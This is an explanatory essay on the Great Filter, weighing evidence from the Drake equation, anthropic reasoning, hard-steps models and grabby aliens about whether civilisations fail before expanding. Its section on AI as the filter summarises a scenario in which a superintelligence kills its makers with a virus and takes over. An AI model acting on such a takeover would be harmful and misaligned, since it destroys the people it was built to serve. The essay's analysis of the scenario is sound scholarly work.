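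How much this matters depends on how severe the remaining filter is. If it lets through one civilisation in a million, up to about a million could have reached our stage in the visible universe before we would expect to see one succeed. Suppose a million did, and the half that built refuges all failed. Someone who had considered every success rate for refuges from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely should now expect them to work about once in 500,000 attempts. But if the filter lets through one civilisation in two, there may have been only one or two before us. If one of them had built refuges and failed, the same person's estimate would fall only from a half to a third.

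Hanson's advice therefore makes most sense if the remaining filter is modest, because Shulman's objection gets stronger as the filter gets larger. If the filter is entirely in the past, no other civilisation has tested precautions like ours, and we can judge them in the ordinary way. Nuclear war, for example, is worth preventing even if it has never destroyed another civilisation.

Evidence of a late filter would make our situation look worse but, oddly, would also make refuges, the obvious response, look less useful. Suppose refuges would raise humanity's chance of survival by five percentage points if the filter is early, and by practically nothing if a severe filter lies ahead. If the probability of a late filter is 20 per cent, refuges add four percentage points to our chance of survival. If the discovery of microbes that arose independently on Mars raised that probability to 40 per cent,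 refuges would add only three.

One possible reply is to do something other civilisations would not have done. *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes choosing a strategy at random, so that humanity does not repeat the decision that every other sensible civilisation made. The post recognises that if those civilisations all acted randomly too, their random choices might be what destroyed them, and suggests choosing at random whether to randomise. That would make our behaviour harder to predict, but the strategy would still have to work, and most strategies chosen at random would be worse than building a refuge.

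Shulman allows for a better kind of exception, in which a bizarre accident gives a civilisation an option that hardly any other had. Humanity would have to recognise such an accident without having met another civilisation to compare itself with. Awareness of the Great Filter would not qualify, because any species that can count stars and notice the absence of aliens could probably think of the idea.

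## The argument that the absence of aliens says little about our future

Bostrom and Hanson find the absence of aliens worrying because, on many seemingly plausible estimates, the galaxy should be full of civilisations. But nobody knows how often life begins on a suitable planet. If the rate could be extremely low, an empty galaxy was always quite likely, and we can infer little from it about what happens to civilisations like ours.

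### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

Astronomers often estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per system with planets, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, the fraction of those on which intelligence evolves, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, and how many years they stay detectable. People usually put in a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that these single guesses create the paradox, because using one number amounts to claiming certainty about the factor's value.

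They demonstrate the problem with nine made-up factors that together give the chance of a civilisation arising at any one star. Each factor could equally well lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1. Multiplying the guesses gives a chance of 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is

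e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴

An empty galaxy would be almost impossible to explain if each factor were fixed at a single estimate. When Sandberg and colleagues instead had a computer draw each factor at random from its whole range, the galaxy came out empty 21.45 per cent of the time.

The mean across draws is still 100 civilisations, but a minority of very crowded galaxies pulls it up. In half of the draws, the expected number is about nine or fewer. A few low factors are also enough to make an empty galaxy likely. If three of the nine factors are 0.01 instead of 0.1, the expected number falls from 100 to 0.1.

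Sandberg and colleagues found the same effect in the published literature. Estimates of the number of civilisations in the galaxy range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64 per cent of them are above 100. When the team randomly recombined the published guesses for the separate factors, the average was 53 million civilisations, but there was a 30 per cent chance of fewer than one.

They then replaced the published guesses with their own view of what scientists know. The origin of life dominates the result. They set the typical rate at one origin per habitable planet, which is generous, but with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. On these figures we had a 52 per cent chance of being alone in the galaxy before anyone looked, and a 38 per cent chance of being alone in the observable universe. The chances after looking depend on which observations one counts:

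| What astronomers have failed to find | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing counted yet | 52% | 38% |
| Civilisations at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| Civilisations within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| Galaxies whose inhabitants use most of the starlight | 66% | 54% |
| Any permanent settlement that has reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

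The last observation also changes the estimates of the individual factors. The median fraction of habitable planets on which life begins falls from 0.64 to about 3 × 10⁻³⁸, while the median lifetime of a detectable civilisation stays at about a million years. The empty sky is mainly evidence that life is rare, and Sandberg and colleagues conclude that it is "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

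Sandberg and colleagues allow an enormous range for the rate at which life originates, partly because of an analogy with protein folding. If a protein found its folded shape by random search, it would need more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do. There was no evolution before life, so the first living things might have required a similarly long search, unless chemistry somehow organised itself. This shows that the rate could be extremely low, but it also shows how badly a random-search estimate can fail. The argument would hold with far less than 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty. Sandberg and colleagues say that the conclusion would change only if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past to less than about seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance of becoming detectable turned out to be radically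 uncertain too.

The model assumes that at least one intelligent species in a hundred becomes detectable and that detectable civilisations last at least a century. These assumptions exclude a late filter that stops all but one civilisation in a billion, so within the model the absence of visible aliens can do little to support that possibility.

We can roughly estimate how much an empty sky should raise the probability of a severe late filter. Sandberg and colleagues find a 32 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, even with every factor except the origin of life set to the most optimistic published estimate. Suppose the sky would certainly look empty if a severe late filter existed, and would have a 32 per cent chance of looking empty if it didn't. An empty sky is then about three times as probable with the filter as without it (1/0.32). A prior probability of 5 per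 cent for the filter should therefore rise to 14 per cent, and one of 20 per cent to 44 per cent.

That isn't negligible, but it is far milder than the result for someone who was sure that life starts easily. If the sky had only a one-in-a-million chance of looking empty without a late filter, a 5 per cent probability of a late filter would rise to more than 99.99 per cent. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a blog post, makes the general point that anyone who already thought a large early filter fairly likely can't update very far on the empty sky.

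### When finding aliens would be bad news

If the absence of aliens tells us little about our future, Bostrom may also have been wrong to dread finding life on Mars. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2017) tests whether such a discovery would be bad news. In the paper, N is the number of planets that could support life, p is the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation at our present level, and q is the chance that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. Bostrom's argument is that the absence of aliens makes pq tiny, so evidence that p is not small implies that q is. The paper's Bayesian analysis found that the answer depends critically on the prior, meaning the probabilities a person assigns to different values of p and q before seeing the evidence.

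Three invented priors, in which all values within each range start out equally likely, illustrate this. They use p = 10⁻ᵃ and q = 10⁻ᵇ, so b measures the late filter in powers of ten, and a b of 2 means that one civilisation in a hundred gets through. With 10²² planets, an empty sky requires a + b to be at least about 22. If astronomers then learned that a species like ours arises once in 10¹¹ planets, or very roughly once per galaxy, a would be 11.

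| Prior | Average b at the start | After seeing an empty sky | After also learning that a = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a from 0 to 200 and b from 0 to 2, independent | 1 | 1.00 | No value of b fits |
| a and b both from 0 to 22, independent | 11 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| a and b always equal, from 0 to 22 | 11 | 16.5 | 11 |

The second row is Bostrom's case, in which finding other civilisations is bad news. In the third, whatever makes civilisations rare also makes them fail, so learning that they are less rare is good news, though a one in 10¹¹ chance of success is still tiny. The first row resembles the view of Sandberg and colleagues. Seeing no aliens barely affects b, but discovering many civilisations would contradict the prior altogether. Someone who held that prior would then have to accept a much worse late filter, or stop believing that expanding civilisations would be visible.

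Exploding stars could in principle link p and q, because the same bursts of radiation might both stop life from evolving and wipe out civilisations. Sandberg and colleagues checked correlations from gamma-ray bursts and from life drifting between planets, and found that their effect was modest. That leaves the choice between the first two rows, and neither seems right. The first rules out a severe late filter by assumption. In the second, a survival rate of one in 10²² is no less likely than one in ten, although it is hard to think of any disaster that would destroy civilisations so reliably. Sandberg and colleagues point out that even if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves, this would do little to explain why we see no aliens.

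A sensible prior probably lies between them, with a long but thin tail for late filters. On such a prior, finding an independent civilisation would be seriously bad news. Finding microbes would matter much less, since most of a could still lie in the steps after them.

### Reasoning from one's own existence

The argument so far relies on asking whether a world would contain any observers like us. If we ask instead how many it would contain, we reach the opposite conclusion, that the filter probably lies ahead. This is the strongest challenge to the idea that the absence of aliens is uninformative.

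Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we should treat a possible world as more probable the more observers in our position it contains. Grace (2010) applied SIA to the Great Filter in *SIA doomsday* by comparing three possible worlds, each with the filter in a different place. Two of these worlds are enough to show the reasoning.

Each world has a million suitable planets, and in each the whole filter lets through one planet in a million. In the early-filter world, one planet reaches our stage and then goes on to colonise space. In the late-filter world, a thousand planets reach our stage, and only one goes further. Nobody has expanded far enough for anyone else to see. If the two worlds start out equally probable, SIA multiplies the odds by the number of civilisations at our stage:

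1,000 : 1

The late filter now has a probability of 99.9 per cent. Even someone who began by giving it 1 per cent would end at about 91 per cent.

A blogger who had objected to this argument withdrew the objection in *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* and accepted that the basic idea is sound. If the filter comes late, more civilisations reach our position, so there are more places where we might be.

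People who reject SIA often prefer the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which we should reason as if we were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. Worlds become more probable if a larger *share* of the class is in our position, regardless of the total number. SSA leads to the doomsday argument that there probably won't be trillions more people, because if there were, we would be surprisingly early humans.

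SIA cancels the ordinary doomsday argument, because it favours worlds with more people by exactly the amount that SSA penalises them. But it doesn't offer the same comfort about the filter. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* discusses why, and says that SSA also gives something close to the doomsday argument when applied to the filter.

In the same two worlds, suppose that every civilisation has 10¹¹ members up to our stage, and that one which later colonises space has 10²⁰ more. About one observer in a billion lives at our stage in the early-filter world, compared with about one in a million in the late-filter world, where a thousand civilisations reach our stage. SSA therefore favours the late filter by the same factor of 1,000 if the reference class includes the colonists. If it includes only people at our stage, the odds don't change, because everyone in the class is in our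 position in both worlds.

Grace's thesis, *Anthropic Reasoning in the Great Filter*, added a third rule called full non-indexical conditioning. Under this rule, we update on the fact that someone has exactly our memories and experiences, without asking which observer we are. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile page, *Katja Grace*, the thesis's main point is that all three rules lead to basically the same conclusion, that future filter steps are larger than we would otherwise think.

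SIA would seriously weaken the argument from uncertainty. Sandberg and colleagues end up estimating that life begins on about 3 × 10⁻³⁸ of habitable planets. A world in which it begins on one planet in ten billion would have more than 10²⁷ times as many inhabited planets, and SIA would favour that world by about the same factor if everything after the origin of life were the same. The argument relies on life being extremely rare to explain why we see no aliens. If life is more common, something else has to explain their absence, and a late filter is an obvious candidate.

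*SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's argument leaves out time. Every argument about the filter depends on dates such as the ages of the galaxy and the universe, which we know roughly. SIA favours worlds with many civilisations at our stage *now*, but those civilisations need not be doomed. If the universe has only recently become friendly to complex life, there could be a thousand young civilisations that can't yet see one another, most of them with excellent prospects. SIA favours that world as much as the one with the late filter. However, the civilisations would have to develop at about the same time, which itself needs an explanation.

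The argument may also fail if a surviving civilisation could run vast numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours, because those people count too. Suppose the one survivor in each of the two worlds created 10²⁰ of them. The two worlds would then have almost the same number of observers, and SIA would barely favour either. A commenter on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* reports that SIA no longer implied doom in a model that included simulations like us. This is only a partial comfort, because we would conclude that we are probably simulated instead of probably doomed.

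Many philosophers think SIA itself is at fault. Bostrom's best-known example against it is the "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times more observers than the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Most people find that absurd, and the case for a late filter also multiplies a theory's probability by its number of observers. But rejecting SIA doesn't by itself remove the problem, since SSA can lead to the same conclusion.

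A person can reject the philosopher's confidence and still think that the number of observers should count for something. Take the person who began by giving a late filter 1 per cent, and suppose they think SIA has a 10 per cent chance of being the right rule. Averaging over the two answers gives

0.1 × 91% + 0.9 × 1% ≈ 10%

So even modest sympathy for SIA can outweigh everything else that this person believes about the filter.

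### Whether the past steps were hard

On any of these approaches, it matters how improbable our own history was. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tried to estimate this from the dates of four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They began with no view about even the order of magnitude of each waiting time, rather than assuming that the transitions were hard steps, and asked what the dates implied.

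After correcting for the observation selection effect, they found, as Hanson did with his locks, that beyond some point making the steps harder no longer makes the dates less likely. If all four steps have the same expected waiting time, and that time grows without limit, the probability density of any particular set of dates approaches 4!/T⁴, where T is the planet's habitable lifetime. The fossil record can therefore be evidence against very quick steps, but it can't rule out extremely slow ones.

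Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the expected times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The size of the excess depends on the longest wait that the prior allows. For a step such as the origin of complex cells, the record is mainly evidence against waits well below a billion years. A prior that runs up to 10²⁰⁰ billion years therefore leaves about 95 per cent of the remaining probability on waits above 10¹⁰ billion years, while a prior that stops at 100 billion years leaves none there. The paper shares two authors with *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* and relies on a similarly wide prior, so its conclusion isn't independent support for that paper.

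The paper lists what could overturn its conclusion, including a model that explains the long delays without rare chance events. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose such a model in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Carter had inferred hard steps from humanity's late arrival because he could think of no reason for evolution to have been greatly delayed, but people who study the Earth's history see the slow build-up of oxygen as an obvious reason.

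Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level of oxygen. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so people could have lived here for only about the last 9 per cent of the Earth's history. Open fires need about 88 per cent of the present level. Complex cells need only a trace of oxygen, which the air lacked until more than two billion years ago. On this view, humans appeared soon after the planet became fit for them.

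Mills and colleagues also argue that a step that seems to have happened only once need not be improbable, because it may have happened several times with only one line of descendants surviving. Their example is an amoeba called *Paulinella*, which acquired its own photosynthetic bacteria about 100 million years ago. Biologists had generally thought that such a merger happened only once, in the ancestors of plants and algae. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about this second merger.

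Once life has begun, it can also prevent life from starting again. Established life may eat or outcompete any new life, and photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life seems to have begun.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and their alternative has gaps. Oxygen can't explain when life or oxygen-producing photosynthesis began, because both came before it. For those steps they suggest other conditions, such as cooler seas or more dry land, though with less evidence. They also acknowledge that the rise of oxygen might itself have been unlikely on most planets. In that case the unlikely step would be geological rather than biological, but it would still be in the past.

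The Great Filter does not seem to depend on the hard-steps model, though it has been described that way. Without hard steps, the absence of visible civilisations would still need explaining. If technological life commonly arises as planets age, the case for a late filter gets stronger, unless expanding civilisations are hard to see.

*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) combines the two views by keeping the hard steps but allowing for the time the planet took to respond to each one. Photosynthesis may have started half a billion years before oxygen built up, and complex cells existed for more than a billion years before large animals did. These delays reduce the number of hard steps needed to explain our late arrival.

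As a rough calculation, if the Earth stays habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and one billion remain, the simple model gives 5.5/(n + 1) = 1, where n is the number of hard steps, so n is between four and five. Subtracting 1.5 billion years of delay gives 4/(n + 1) = 1, or three steps. Watson's more careful version gives two or three. Having fewer steps doesn't make the filter smaller, however, because each step can still be arbitrarily improbable.

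Watson thinks astronomers may find planets around other stars that have life but almost no oxygen in their atmospheres, as the early Earth did, but probably won't find any with an atmosphere like today's Earth. By contrast, Mills and colleagues expect that if there are no hard steps at all, oxygen-rich atmospheres and signs of technology will be common on older Earth-like planets. By Bostrom's reasoning, we should hope that Watson is right.

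### Grabby aliens

Even if civilisations that colonise space are fairly common, we may fail to see them for a reason that is no bad sign for our future. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes quiet civilisations, which stay small, fade away or leave few visible traces, from "grabby" ones. A grabby civilisation expands in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies and stops only when it meets another. Any civilisation like ours that arose inside that space would notice the changes.

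The model has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues think they can estimate each to within roughly a factor of four:

- **The power n.** The chance that a grabby civilisation has arisen in a region by time t grows as tⁿ. They estimate n from the number of hard steps in the Earth's history and take 6 as a middle value, within a plausible range of 3 to 12.
- **The timescale k.** The full expression is (t/k)ⁿ, so k determines how soon such civilisations appear. They estimate it by treating the present date as a typical one for a grabby civilisation to begin, on the assumption that we have some chance of starting one.
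- **The speed of expansion.** If it were slow, we should see enormous altered regions in the sky. If it is close to the speed of light, most places from which we could see such a region have already been swallowed by it, so observers who remain usually see nothing. Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

The model's main attraction is that it explains why we are early. About 95 per cent of stars will last longer than the Sun, some of them two thousand times as long. If producing a civilisation takes six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth is a million times as likely to produce one. Nearly all civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99 per cent should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three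 hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Grabby civilisations, which expand and prevent others from arising in the space they control, will fill the universe long before advanced life has had time to appear on most habitable planets. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore have arisen early. "If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that we or our descendants could meet them in 200 million to two billion years.

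Our earliness could have other explanations. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that planets around red dwarfs, the smallest and longest-lived stars, are uninhabitable, which would rule out most of the civilisations that might otherwise arise after ours. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path much like the Earth's. Ocean worlds, for instance, avoid many of the problems that planets around small stars face. Our early date is also less surprising if Watson is right that there were two or three hard steps. The surprise depends on treating humanity as a typical draw from all the civilisations that will ever exist, a form of self-sampling that some people reject.

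If the model is right, an empty sky is not a warning about our future, because we would see one whether humanity had a good chance of expanding or a terrible one. Grabby civilisations are too far away and approaching too fast for us to see them yet. The model does not establish our own chance of expanding, which depends on how many civilisations stay quiet for each one that becomes grabby.

Hanson and colleagues suppose there are R quiet civilisations for every grabby one, so a quiet civilisation has a 1/R chance of becoming grabby. If n is 6, R has to exceed about 10,000 before we should expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one that is active now, R has to exceed ten million, even if such civilisations last a million years. A Twitter poll by one of them put humanity's R at about 2.5. People who give estimates that low should expect the search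 for alien signals to fail.

By the same numbers, if we found the ruins of a single independent civilisation in the Milky Way, we would naturally conclude that fewer than one in 10,000 gets much further than we have. So Bostrom's fear survives in this model, but it would take such a discovery to justify it. SIA supports the same fear without any discovery. Hanson and colleagues note that it favours values of R in direct proportion to their size, because a larger R means more civilisations in our position.

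*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that autonomous machines might spread in ways that leave only weak traces. If so, the absence of galaxies with obviously redirected starlight would show only that the most conspicuous civilisations are rare. The paper recommends looking for small signs nearby and cites a proposal to search images of the Moon for alien artefacts.

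Hanson and colleagues had considered a similar possibility, that the changes are too subtle for us to have noticed. In that case, we can't use the empty sky to estimate the speed of expansion, and astronomers might find the edges of alien territory as faint circular arcs. The quieter the expansion, the less we can infer from the sky about any filter, early or late. But if quiet machines had reached the solar system, we would still need to explain why they left it looking untouched, and one suggestion about machine behaviour can't explain that for every civilisation.

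### Disagreements about data and about inference

Better observations could settle several of these disputes. Telescopes can test for oxygen on older Earth-like planets and life on planets around red dwarfs. Fossils may show that a step once thought unique happened twice. Searches of the Moon or the sky for faint artefacts could help us judge whether we should have noticed an expanding civilisation.

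The dispute over priors is also partly about data. People currently have no rule for deciding how much probability to give to rates of life's origin that differ by a hundred orders of magnitude. If chemists learnt to produce simple life in the laboratory, that range might narrow a great deal. If uncertainty about all the past steps fell below about seven orders of magnitude, Sandberg and colleagues would have to accept that an empty sky is evidence about the future.

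We have to choose between self-indication and self-sampling, and decide who belongs in the reference class, by argument rather than observation. Two people could agree on every fact about planets, fossils and the sky and still differ by a factor of a thousand in the odds they give a late filter over an early one, because they disagree about whether the number of people in our position is evidence.

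## Which failures to reach maturity could be the Great Filter

Bostrom concluded in 2008 that if the Great Filter lies ahead, we must expect humanity to "go extinct before reaching technological maturity", since we have no reason to think we will be luckier than other species at our stage. A late filter by itself means only that almost no civilisation like ours goes on to expand visibly through space. Bostrom adds that the others die out before they are able to colonise anything.

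### Maturity and visible expansion

A civilisation is mature once it has certain capabilities, whether or not it uses them, but it gets through the Great Filter only by spreading visibly and lasting. A mature civilisation that stays at home therefore hasn't got through the filter. If every civilisation at our stage matured and stayed at home, the sky would look as empty as it does now, and humanity would have excellent prospects of reaching maturity.

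A civilisation could also expand without maturing. In 1998 Hanson thought that people could almost build slow, self-sufficient starships already, if they were rich enough. Our descendants might cross the galaxy in such ships over many millions of years and never learn to stop ageing or emulate a brain. They would have passed the Great Filter, but they would count as permanently stagnant under Bostrom's 2013 classification.

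Advanced technology might give a civilisation less reason to spread. Hanson mentions that it might be fairly easy to create "baby universes" with unlimited resources, but that the process might reliably stop ordinary colonists from leaving the area, perhaps by setting off an explosion as large as a supernova. A civilisation that saved its energy for a colder universe, as Bostrom suggests, might also look idle for a very long time, though it would probably have to gather the fuel before the stars burned it.

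So Bostrom's inference needs a further premise, that civilisations able to colonise space nearly always do so in a way we would notice.

### How reliable a filter has to be

Bostrom's test for a late filter is that the danger must plausibly destroy virtually every sufficiently advanced civilisation, not just have a good chance of destroying humanity.

Let M be the number of civilisations that have reached our stage near enough, and long enough ago, for us to see the results of an expansion. Let s be the chance that each one goes on to expand visibly. If their fates are independent, the chance that none succeeds is

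(1 − s)ᴹ ≈ e^(−Ms)

If a danger has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of ten civilisations, there is about a 35 per cent chance that none gets through. Among a million civilisations, a danger that stops 99.9 per cent still leaves about a thousand. An empty sky is then likely only if s, the chance that a given civilisation gets through, is around one in a million or less.

Nobody knows M, which could be zero if life is rare enough. But the test shows why a danger can be likely to kill us and still be a poor explanation for why we see no other civilisations. If there had been a million civilisations, a danger that destroyed half of them would still have left 500,000.

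### Natural disasters and recurrent collapse

Bostrom thinks asteroids and supervolcanoes do not qualify as the Great Filter, because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests instead that the filter may have no single cause and may lie "simply in the statistics of survival in a generally dangerous universe". It names gamma-ray bursts, which are brief and extremely powerful flashes of radiation, as possibly the closest known thing to a Great Filter.

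Accumulated danger could stop life from lasting the billions of years that intelligence seems to need, but that would be an early filter. The period between our stage and expansion could be much shorter. At a natural extinction risk of 0.05 per cent a century, the top of the range that Cremer and Kemp report, a civilisation has about a 95 per cent chance of surviving for 10,000 years. Even if civilisations needed a million years to begin expanding, about one in 150 would survive that long.

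Recurrent collapse fails as a candidate for the Great Filter for a similar reason. Bostrom cites the falls of the Roman Empire and the Maya, but notes that a thousand-year delay is trivial when some planets are billions of years older than Earth. A species could fail a thousand times before succeeding and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago.

Whether recurrent collapse could be the Great Filter depends on the chance of success in each attempt. A planet where civilisation rose and fell every 10,000 years would get 100,000 attempts in a billion years. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to an expansion, the chance that they all failed would be less than one in 10⁴³. They would be more likely than not to all fail only if the chance of success per attempt were below about one in 144,000. Recurrent collapse could therefore work as a filter only if something brought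 civilisation down almost every time.

### Plateaus and bans on colonisation

A civilisation that never advances much beyond our level, or that permanently forbids anyone to leave, would not be visible from far away. But it is hard to explain why nearly all civilisations would end up like this.

Hanson criticises several scientists for assuming, without giving a reason, that advanced civilisations would not colonise space. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, thought that civilisations would either destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or lose their aggressive and territorial tendencies. Hanson replies that this could account for a substantial part of the filter only if it happened "with a very high reliability". He knows of no evidence that a tendency to colonise goes with a tendency to fight, after accounting for powerful groups doing more of both. Even if a crisis left only people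 who preferred to stay at home, he would expect some of their descendants to want to leave, as long as society allowed them to differ.

Preventing that would take a strong world government. Hanson thinks it would have to regulate childbearing, local economic growth and the spread of ideas, and be undemocratic enough to keep the same competition from returning through politics. Humanity might conceivably end up with such a government, but it is much harder to believe that a million different species would, unless something common to all of them pushed them towards it.

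Surveillance and mind control technology might be the common factor. If it is easy enough to develop, rulers on every inhabited planet could eventually make themselves impossible to overthrow. But some of those rulers would presumably want more territory, so the technology doesn't explain a ban on colonisation unless rulers also widely shared a motive for one.

### Technologies that destroy their inventors

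Bostrom thinks the most likely late filter is a technology that virtually all advanced civilisations discover and that almost always leads to disaster. Civilisations could share this cause of failure because the laws of physics are the same everywhere. Both the discovery and the resulting disaster would still have to be very reliable. Even if 99.9 per cent of civilisations discovered the technology and it destroyed 99.9 per cent of those, about one in 500 would survive.

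The disaster would also have to come early. Hanson pointed out that a devastating war would need to happen before people dispersed across the solar system, unless it could destroy the Sun. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million avoids war or ecological ruin. Even that rate would leave most of a filter of 10²² unexplained.

In 2019 Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gave this idea a more exact form. He supposes that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely" unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

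- **Limited policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way of solving problems that require all states to cooperate.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

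His main example is an alternative history of the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In this version, Szilard realises that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. He cannot keep the secret for long, because other physicists will work it out, and he can't persuade them to stop without telling them why. At best, the survivors of many destroyed cities live without glass or electricity under brutal surveillance. At worst, society disintegrates until nobody can put a bomb together, and any civilisation that later relearns how to make glass and electric generators faces the same danger.

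Although the worst case falls short of extinction, it is an unusually plausible cause of repeated collapse because it would return every time people rebuilt. In his remark about a thousand failures, Bostrom assumes that some later attempt would go better, but his own example shows how every attempt might fail for the same reason.

The vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't establish a late filter, though. Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. With 8 billion people, the first threshold is 1.2 billion deaths, and humanity could recover from that. He mentions a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophes but does not rely on it. He leaves open whether even the weaker version is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident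 that it is false.

He also assumes a "recognizably human" range of motives, but a filter would have to stop species with very different motives. If one person in a billion would use an easy doomsday weapon, a world of 8 billion people would contain about eight such people, and the chance of there being none would be about 0.03 per cent. If the proportion were a hundred times smaller, that chance would be about 92 per cent. A species only somewhat less prone to mass murder than ours might therefore get past the filter.

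The astronomer Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that humans could reduce the proportion too. Ye Wenjie is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose suffering in China's Cultural Revolution leads her to invite aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković thinks that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, so limiting totalitarian movements would make it smaller. His evidence here is mostly a novel, which can describe a mechanism well but can't show how common it is.

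Ćirković also objects to comparing invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn. Engineers develop technologies in steps that depend on one another, and he thinks researchers could map the possibilities, identify the dangerous inventions and leave them alone. A complete map may be impossible, but this matters less for the Great Filter than for policy, because a technology can be the Great Filter only if almost every civilisation fails to foresee the danger or foresees it and fails to act.

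Some civilisations might escape destruction by adopting the policing and world government that Bostrom discusses. A government that relied on watching everyone would have good reason to forbid settlements several light years away, which could supply the missing motive for a ban on colonisation. A vulnerable world might therefore destroy some civilisations and stop the rest from spreading. This is speculative, but it would make the combined filter more reliable than either part alone.

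### Artificial intelligence as the filter

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett proposes AI as a danger that every technological species might meet. He argues that AI develops much faster than space travel, so a species would probably create superintelligent machines while it still lived on one planet, where a single disaster could kill everyone. Settling several planets might protect it, but that could take many decades or centuries.

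Garrett estimates that technical civilisations last 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, the number N that are broadcasting in the galaxy at any time is

N ≈ 0.01L

where L is how long each one lasts in years. This gives one or two civilisations, few enough to explain why radio searches have found nothing.

Destruction by AI does much less to explain why nobody has colonised the galaxy. The same figures imply one new civilisation every century, or about 50 million if that rate had held for five billion years. Even if AI had destroyed all but one in a million, about 50 would have survived, and a single one that expanded might have left traces everywhere.

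A takeover by AI could be a complete catastrophe for the species that built it and still lead to a civilisation that we should be able to see. Garrett suggests that a superintelligence might find its makers a nuisance and kill them with a virus. The superintelligence would survive, and he accepts that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. Hanson had already suggested in 1998 that fast, self-reproducing machine intelligences able to travel through space might be possible within a few centuries.

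Garrett's argument needs calamities that end both the biological and the machine civilisation, and he describes them that way. In one of his examples that fits, automated weapons might escalate a conflict into a nuclear war long before any machine could survive without people. A system clever enough to kill its makers but unable to maintain its own power supply would also end both civilisations. Both scenarios are possible, but to be the Great Filter they would have to happen on nearly every world before anyone built a more capable machine.

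Another possibility is that the machines survive but choose not to expand. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the astronomer Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations will leave more of their major decisions to AI, which might see no point in expanding for prestige or romance. The paper replies that a rational machine would have other reasons to spread, such as collecting scientific data and keeping backup copies of knowledge and living things.

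It also calculates that this would be cheap. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of

½ × 10 kg × (3 × 10⁶ m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

This is about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, or the energy of the sunlight that falls on one square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. A civilisation that launched one probe a year for 10,000 years could reach each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. The estimate leaves out losses during launch and the energy needed to slow the probe down, but these would have to be enormous for the programme to use a large share of the energy available to a civilisation with industry in space. Machines might still not expand for some reason nobody has thought of, but that reason would have to apply to nearly all of them.

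### Civilisations that choose restraint

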